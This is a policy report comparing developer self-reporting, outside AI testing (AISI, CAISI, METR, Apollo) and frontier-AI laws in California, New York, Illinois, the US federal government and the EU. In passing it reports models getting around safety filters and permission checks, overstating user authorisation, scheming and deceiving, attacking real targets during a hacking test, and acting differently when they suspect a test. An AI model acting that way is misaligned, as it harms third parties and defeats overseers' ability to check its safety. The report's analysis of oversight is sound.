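Some developers have also published their reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, Google's version of a system card, about three weeks later. It told the news site TechCrunch that the initial release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Both explanations have some merit, since neither company had promised a full report on every product. But they also show a weakness of voluntary reporting: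 the developer decides which releases need a report.

The pace of the work can also cause delay. Anthropic's August risk report covered events only up to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz thinks this gap would have been fine a year earlier but is now quite long. The company still took account of the disclosures at the end of July because they were so important.

### What the developer stands to gain

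A developer knows its own model best, partly because its staff can watch it do thousands of ordinary tasks. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found that the model had worked around a safety filter or a broken permission check in fewer than one in 10,000 of the monitored outputs, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. An outside tester with a few weeks of access would probably have missed these cases.

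The August risk report also covered "Model 2", which Anthropic had not released. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. People outside the company know about that gap only because Anthropic published it.

The developer has a conflict of interest because it sets the pass mark and earns money when the model passes. Law schools with diploma privilege had a milder version of this conflict, because a school that failed one student lost at most some tuition, while a developer that holds back a model may lose months of sales and its market lead.

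Competition raises the financial cost of caution. In August, OpenAI paused some of its work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that this difference could put the two companies on separate release schedules while both were preparing to sell shares to the public. A delay before the sale could lower the price investors would pay.

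A public listing might also make developers more careful, because investors can sue a company that misleads them about its risks. Anthropic, for example, made a more alarming statement about the AI research threshold in a securities filing, where a misleading omission could be costly, than in the system card. But the filing covered future models as well as current ones, so the difference may be innocent.

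Reputation adds to this incentive. Businesses are unlikely to give a model access to their files if it has a record of ignoring instructions, so the faults OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra were commercial problems as well as safety problems. The incentive is much weaker for dangers that customers would never notice. A company that uses a model to write software has little reason to care whether the model could also help someone make a biological weapon, and most victims of such a weapon would not be customers. Liability could partly make up for this, but only if a court could trace the harm to the model and the developer could afford to pay for it.

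In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared safety standards. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before taking AI past each of a series of agreed limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises the company's reasoning that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. The argument is convincing, but it also serves OpenAI's interests, since the company had just paused when a competitor had not. OpenAI has not yet specified where the first limit should be or what a developer would have to do to pass it.

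## What do outside tests of AI models find, and what do they miss?

OpenAI's proposal for shared limits doesn't specify who would check that a developer had met them. A few outside organisations already examine frontier models, and their record gives some idea of what such checks can add. They have less power than bar examiners, whose test a new law graduate in Illinois must pass before practising. A developer usually decides whether outsiders may see its model before release, which version they get and for how long.

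### Four outside testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, is a publicly funded research organisation within the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. It tests models before and after release, and according to a UK government factsheet, developers use the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

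Developers give the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) access to their models voluntarily. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). AISI received a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2. The institute publishes some of its results, but its first public analysis of trends came about two years after it began testing.

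The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. CAISI has also published evaluations of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, which it did not need permission to test because anyone can download their weights.

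METR, the non-profit that reviewed Mythos 5.2, is funded by donations. It says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and free tokens, the units in which developers measure and charge for a model's use. A developer that disliked METR's findings could not cut off its income, but could refuse it further access. METR also has to keep information confidential under a policy with six levels (METR, 2026), and its staff discuss some unreleased models only by codename.

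Apollo Research looks for signs that a model deceives people or pursues aims of its own. Developers have typically given Apollo a version of the model shortly before release and then summarised its findings in their system cards. The public therefore often learns Apollo's findings from the company whose model it tested.

### Faults that outsiders found

In 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws and showed that an attacker could combine them to take over computers the agent was using. OpenAI reported that the attack worked about half the time and that the company fixed the flaws within one business day. Outside testing works best in cases like this, where the testers had skills the developer's team lacked or hadn't applied, and both sides could see whether the attack worked.

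Apollo's best-known result was harder to interpret because it was probably right about the version tested, but users got a different one. In 2025, Apollo found so much scheming and deception in an early version of Claude Opus 4 that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally. Anthropic published the advice in its system card and linked the behaviour to a problem that its own tests had also found. It then released a later version in which it believed it had largely fixed the problem.

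### Anthropic's August risk report

The clearest case of an outsider contradicting a developer's account is METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". A doubling was the company's threshold for AI research.

METR had read a private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

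Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate, so it wasn't false, but it left out how narrow the margin was and how unsure the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the early-warning threshold, a possibility readers could not have inferred from the public version.

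METR also made its own estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing and headcount. Anthropic gave them free tokens, which they used mostly to analyse data, but did not otherwise pay them.

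Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score. They compared how quickly the company's models, including unreleased ones, improved on this index before and after October 2025. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Most of the team still settled on about two, partly because of evidence they couldn't publish, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

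Anthropic's threshold also counts only progress that AI has caused. METR made a rough guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, which is below the threshold, although the top of METR's range would put it well above. METR therefore had good grounds for saying that the public report understated the possibility of a doubling, but it did not prove that the doubling had happened. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

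Readers can't settle the matter themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

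Anthropic's reason is plausible, and helping rivals to accelerate could be dangerous. But the redactions left the public relying on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, because METR doesn't profit from a release, but a published result that other researchers could test would be much better. Bar examiners keep questions secret too, though the court they answer to can ask to see them. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand the full version of METR's assessment.

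Companies sometimes withhold less information. METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions.

Anthropic also limited what METR could examine. Midway through the autumn project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies, a concern bar examiners don't have about law schools.

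METR worked from records and interviews. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so the project was closer to an audit than to an external test. The project succeeded mainly because METR could read what Anthropic had written privately and had no reason to prefer the more comfortable wording.

METR (2026) had already disagreed with Anthropic in May, when it concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claims about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before it could do all of the work.

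### When outsiders agree

Outside reviewers often accept a developer's main conclusion, as METR did in November on the level of catastrophic risk. In its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful acts that a model takes on its own initiative. But METR disputed parts of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had given METR drafts with and without the redactions so the reviewers could judge whether the cuts misled readers.

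The following March, METR reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the second version, found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have helped in some places.

This kind of agreement is useful because it shows that a competent outsider thought the company's conclusion followed from the evidence it shared, but it can't show that the company ran the right tests or handed over every unfavorable result. After the 2025 pilot, METR warned that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

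An outside tester's agreement with a developer means more when the tester has produced its own evidence. If AISI attacks a model's safeguards with its own staff and methods and fails to break them, the developer has passed a test it didn't design. But a weak attack could also fail, and testers rarely publish enough for others to judge how hard they tried.

### Can a standard examination stay valid?

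A common test for AI models would let governments compare developers, as the Uniform Bar Examination lets states compare candidates. But tests of AI models stop being useful much sooner than bar examinations do.

NCBE can use the same kinds of question for decades because most candidates at each sitting are new and have seen at most a small sample of old questions. An AI model learns from an enormous amount of text, which may include the test and its answers. SWE-bench Verified, once the leading test of programming ability, consisted of 500 real problems from public software projects, so the correct fixes were already online. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create it, announced that the test had lost its value.

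OpenAI gave two reasons. Models had seen some of the problems during training, which can inflate their scores. Many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. An examiner who knew only the final score could not tell which error was larger.

A secret test is harder to leak, but it can still become too easy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document of that name, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had "saturated", meaning that models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. A bar examination would have the same problem if everyone scored 390 out of 400.

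When tests stop being informative, developers and reviewers have to rely more on opinion. In October, Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that model improvement had sped up by a factor of only about two. The two figures can differ because a researcher who finishes a program in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the experiment to run.

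Low scores can mislead too, because testers may not give a model the instructions, tools or time it needs to show what it can do. In one evaluation on unpublished machine-learning research, Claude Mythos Preview failed to find the final insight, but it was working under severe time limits, so the result was only a lower bound on its ability. It is therefore easier to prove that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Outside testers are at a disadvantage because they usually have less time with the model than its developer and know less about how to get the best from it.

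Test results also depend on which version of a model is tested. A developer can train a model further after the test, give it new tools or change its filters. AISI tested Mythos 5 on hacking without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Testing without safeguards is a sensible way to find out what the underlying model can do, but it shows little about how well the public version would resist misuse, so a complete examination would test both versions.

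Even a correct finding can become out of date. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, as it stood on or before 21 July 2026, and found several. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this, so the public has only OpenAI's word that the patches work.

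A standard examination could work despite these problems if someone kept replacing the questions, retested models after important changes and spent enough on drawing out their abilities. It would be more like a regular inspection than the UBE, which a candidate can pass once and use for years. This would be expensive but possible, at least for abilities such as writing software or finding security flaws. Testing whether a model behaves well is harder.

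### Models that suspect a test

Models increasingly notice that they may be being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as people intend.

Law graduates know when they are taking the bar examination, but the result is still useful because they can't write down law they never learned. Awareness matters much more when the test is of conduct. If an applicant knew that a stranger asking for help was a bar examiner checking her honesty, her answer would reveal little about how she treats clients. Similarly, a model's awareness that it is being tested undermines tests of its honesty more than tests of its knowledge and skill, although a model could also hide an ability by performing badly on purpose.

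The 96% figure counts how often Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test, not how often this changed what it did, so it doesn't show that the model behaved well only because it suspected a test. Anthropic's own measure comes closer to measuring the effect on behavior. Its researchers used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the awareness was connected to a specific choice the model made. According to cheema, 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

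Even this measure does not show the direction of the effect. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual to make a good impression, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

AISI saw what may have been the second effect in July, when Mythos 5 took actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking test with internet access. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in a simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

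Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think it is in a simulation. This is good advice, because a developer with a product to sell will be tempted to dismiss a bad result on the grounds that the model "knew it was a test", and the July incident shows that a model can be wrong about that. Good behaviour in a suspected test deserves less weight, because a safe model and a deceptive one would both show it.

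This uncertainty also makes apparent progress hard for outsiders to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being evaluated caused the improvement. More tests of the same kind would not settle this, because the models would be expected to do well in either case.

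A model's awareness of being tested has already stopped one outside test from reaching a verdict. Apollo got access to an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, less than two weeks before its release. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour, but thought the results provided little evidence either way because the model so often mentioned that it might be under evaluation. Useful experiments would have taken much longer, so Apollo gave no formal assessment, which was more honest than reporting a pass. If a bar examiner refused to certify results because every candidate had seen the questions, the candidates would not get their licences, but Claude Opus 4.6 was released without Apollo's formal assessment.

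AISI expects the problem to get worse. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. More realistic tests would help, and so would watching models in ordinary use, which developers are much better placed to do than outsiders.

### How much a second test adds

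Suppose developers finish 100 models, five of which are unsafe. Their internal tests catch four of the unsafe models. For simplicity, assume the tests also pass all 95 safe models. An outside tester then examines the 96 models the developers want to release, one of which is unsafe.

If the outside test catches 60% of the unsafe models that internal tests miss, then over 1,000 models, four unsafe ones would get through on average instead of ten. But if the outsider uses similar tests and has the same blind spots as the developer, it might catch only 10% of the misses, and nine would still get through.

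With a false-alarm rate of 5%, each test will also wrongly hold back an average of 4.75 of the 95 safe models.

| Outside test | Unsafe models released | Safe models wrongly held | Safe models held per unsafe model caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | n/a |
| Catches 60% of internal misses | 0.4 | 4.75 | about 8 |
| Catches 10% of internal misses | 0.9 | 4.75 | about 48 |

Whether eight safe models are too many to hold depends on how much harm false alarms and unsafe models would do. If a false alarm means three weeks of extra testing for a developer and an unsafe model could help someone start an epidemic, the better test is clearly worth having. The case is much weaker at 48 to one, particularly if the unsafe model would only have given users some bad legal advice.

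A government can't tell from a tester's overall success rate which of these situations it is in. An outside test could catch three of the five unsafe models, an apparently respectable 60%, even though nearly all its successes were among the four that the developer had already stopped. The important result is the one for the fifth model, which the developer did not stop. Bar examinations have a similar weakness because they partly repeat the information in law school grades.

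Each additional tester brings a smaller gain. A second outside test that also caught 60% of misses, independently of the first, would reduce the average number of unsafe releases from 0.4 to 0.16. But it would wrongly hold back about 4.5 more safe models, or 19 for each additional unsafe one it caught. If it tended to miss the same unsafe models as the first test, that ratio would be even higher.

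These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The cases suggest the real numbers differ by type of danger. CAISI's security specialists found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed, so 60% may be plausible for hacking and similar risks. The figure for hidden misalignment is probably closer to 10%, because a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could deceive both the developer and outside testers.

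Governments could better measure how often testers find faults by giving them models with known faults. Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025, when it trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could question the model but not examine its weights or training data, failed. One experiment with four teams can't establish a general detection rate, but the fourth team had roughly the access that most outside testers get.

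## What does the law require beyond the developer's word?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but none requires developers to let outsiders test their models. The federal government tests some models for hacking ability if their developers agree. The European Union comes closest to requiring outside tests, through a code of practice with some large exceptions.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What outsiders examine | Who chooses them |
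|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Nothing, unless the developer invites them | Developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Nothing, unless the developer invites them | Developer |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Whether the developer complied with the law | Developer |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary testing framework completed in August 2026 | The model's hacking ability | Federal government |
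| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties in force since August 2025 | The model's most serious risks | Usually the developer |

### Publishing a framework and following it

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first of the three state laws to take effect. New York later rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to closely resemble SB 53. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

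These companies must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' comparison of the state laws, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), California allows 15 days to report an incident and New York allows 72 hours. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million in California and, for repeat violations, $3 million in New York.

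Before these laws, a safety framework was largely a voluntary promise. Now a large developer in California breaks the law if it ignores its own framework, which is an improvement. The states list the topics a framework must cover, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, but the company still writes the framework and chooses the thresholds. A developer can comply easily by promising little, and precise, demanding promises add legal risk, so company lawyers may prefer vague wording.

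Both laws also require a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins calls this "a self-described policy commitment" and contrasts it with a duty to hire an auditor. A company could presumably comply by writing that it rarely uses third parties.

According to Brookings, a think tank, California is starting with disclosure and gathering evidence for later regulation so that it does not halt the development of a valuable technology. This makes sense for risks that nobody yet knows how to measure, but its weakness is that most of the evidence will come from the companies.

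### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026. Latham & Watkins describes it as the first American law to require third-party audits of large AI developers.

The final text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same thresholds as California and New York. A frontier developer is anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later rounds of training, so a company can pass the threshold by training an existing model further. The audit applies only to large frontier developers, whose gross revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

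The Act is about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

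From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days before the duty begins. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with one section of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish a framework covering ten topics, follow it, and report on its models. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

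An audit of this kind checks whether the developer followed its procedures, without examining the model itself. Suppose the law had applied when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. An auditor could have checked whether the company ran its 16-hour biology exercise as planned, summarised the results accurately and got the right person's approval. The auditor would not have had to decide whether those results showed that the model could replace a rare weapons expert. The Act also does not require anyone outside the company to repeat the exercise or try a different one.

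### What the auditor sees and reports

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it publishes under the Act. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not mention access to the model itself, so an auditor who wanted to test it would have to argue that access was necessary for checking compliance.

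Access to unredacted documents could still be valuable. METR compared the private and public versions of Anthropic's August risk report only because the company invited it to, whereas an Illinois auditor would have a legal right to similar documents. It is less clear what the auditor could do if two such versions differed, because the exception for reasonable statements would probably protect wording as defensible as Anthropic's.

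The auditor must state in the report whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material departures and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have real authority. The rest of the report must cover the audit's methods, the information reviewed, the staff involved and their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report.

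Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

State officials may not see much more than the public does. The developer sends the redacted report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and the Act gives both offices access on request to the report "with redactions". The Act does not clearly give them a right to the full report, though the legislature evidently thought they might obtain it, because another clause exempts any unredacted copies they hold from public records requests.

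### What Illinois can punish

The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. A company can incur them by failing to hire an auditor, breaking its own framework, making a forbidden statement or not reporting an incident. A critical audit is not a violation in itself, although the attorney general could use it as evidence of one. Members of the public cannot sue under the Act.

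The fines are small. Even for a company that only just qualifies, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and delaying a release could cost much more. Bad publicity from a critical audit may be a stronger deterrent.

Illinois can't use the audit to stop a release. A developer that fails can keep selling its model, whereas a graduate who fails the state's bar examination cannot practise law there. From January 2027 a large developer may not operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts. The civil penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed.

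The duty to report incidents also has gaps. Developers must normally report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but the definition generally requires death, injury or harm on the scale of a catastrophe. An incident can also qualify if a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 would probably not have qualified. The Act does require large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. OpenAI might have reported the problem there, but only if it had recognised it first.

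Another law firm's analysis, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers will operate in all of them. OpenAI has encouraged other states to adopt the same core elements. The analysis is probably right about frameworks and incident reports, but Illinois alone is setting the national standard for audits, much as if it were the only state to inspect law schools whose graduates practised everywhere.

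### Offering a model to the government

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Unlike the state laws, the order deals with what a model can do, though only in cybersecurity. It requires several agencies to build a classified set of tests for hacking ability and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government systems, decides which models have reached that level.

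The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a company can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other "trusted partners", and the two can choose those partners together. The partners' early access is partly meant to help them strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

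Thirty days is more than twice as long as Apollo Research had with Claude Opus 4.6 and may be enough to find out whether a model can break into computer networks, particularly for an agency with the NSA's expertise. But the order does not cover tests of whether a model could help make a biological weapon or would deceive its users.

Under the order, no result in these tests can keep a model off the market. Nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", which is slightly narrower than the ban on mandatory licensing or approval that Defense One (2026) reported. Congress could still create such a requirement. The administration also has means of acting against a model outside the order. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July briefing for legislators by the Congressional Research Service, mentions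 that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities.

The NSA needs a developer's consent to examine a model before release. Breaking Defense (2026) argued that developers cannot opt out of the agency's oversight, because the order directs it to build its tests whether or not they cooperate. That is true of building the tests, and the NSA can presumably run them on any model it can buy or download, but not on an unreleased one. Anthropic's decision to bypass the UK AI Security Institute with Mythos 5.1 shows how easily a company can skip a voluntary test.

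The Congressional Research Service also notes that the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, or the review too short to find the risks. It adds that the order provides no new money and could put sensitive details about many models in federal systems, making those systems attractive targets for spies and criminals.

### A framework the public cannot read

The White House finished the framework by its August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, and that the companies that attended a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement. The administration did not publish the framework. It also did not disclose the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using them, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework,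 keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

The order itself makes parts of the scheme secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the testing process and the threshold are classified. The framework is not, but a White House official told Axios that the government was not going to "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies would receive the details, so neither the public nor America's allies would know them.

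There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. If they leaked, a developer could train a model on them, and attackers might learn which techniques the government considers most dangerous. But these reasons don't justify hiding everything else. NCBE keeps its bar examination questions secret, but candidates know which subjects it covers, what score they need in each state and how long a score stays valid. An AI company that isn't part of the White House talks may not know whether its next model is covered. Fortune reported that smaller developers were unhappy about this.

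The Next Web, a technology news site, called the arrangement a "de facto gating mechanism" that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge. The criticism that companies can't evaluate or challenge it is fair, but calling it a gating mechanism goes further than the public evidence, because the order gives no penalty for refusing to take part. A company that sells to the federal government may find it difficult to refuse, but outsiders can't read the document containing the terms that would settle the question.

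### Europe's external evaluators

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the American laws. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". Developers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks they find. The Act does not specify whether the developer's own staff or outsiders do the testing.

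The accompanying code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to go beyond an audit and have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models, in addition to their own staff.

Signatories can skip external evaluation if the new model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early enough for suitable evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. The first exception avoids repetition but depends on a judgement that the developer makes initially. The second could matter more because there are so few qualified testers. A company that offered poor terms might also get no applicants.

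Developers can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice, but they must meet the duties in the AI Act either way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused and has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signatories must justify the level of risk they accept, but they still choose it, so a developer in effect sets its own pass mark even when someone else runs the test.

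The Commission has more power than an American state to challenge that judgement. Under the Act's timetable, it could start enforcing these duties in August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. How much European testing adds will depend on how willing the Commission is to use these powers against large American firms.

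*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, finds that countries and American states are converging on the broad outline of regulation but disagree on definitions and scope. The gap between thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations is one of the simpler examples, but the difference between auditing a company and testing its model matters more.

### Congress and the state laws

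Congress could replace the Illinois audit before the first one takes place. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on frontier AI for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also proposed independent organisations to verify developers' safety work.

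The two representatives and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees the same day. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the July version would bar states from imposing their own duties on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reporting. It names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

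In return, the bill would require an annual audit of every large developer nationwide. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to retain a federally licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is much harder to judge than whether the company followed its own framework, and closer to what a bar examiner decides.

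A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to notify the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could temporarily suspend the model. Defying such an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. The bill would replace the state laws with a stronger federal one, which seems a good trade for safety if Congress kept these provisions and the government enforced them.

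It is too early to tell what the final terms would be. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a separate Senate draft would override state AI laws, create a duty of care for developers and let the government block some releases. Negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about who would run the safety tests.

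As of early December 2026, Congress had passed neither proposal, and the state laws remained in force. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argues that only Congress can override them. EPIC has contested every federal attempt to do so since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

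### Who checks the auditor?

In Illinois the developer will choose and pay its auditor. The Act bans either side from having a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The Act does not limit how many years the same firm can serve, and it does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell advice to the developer.

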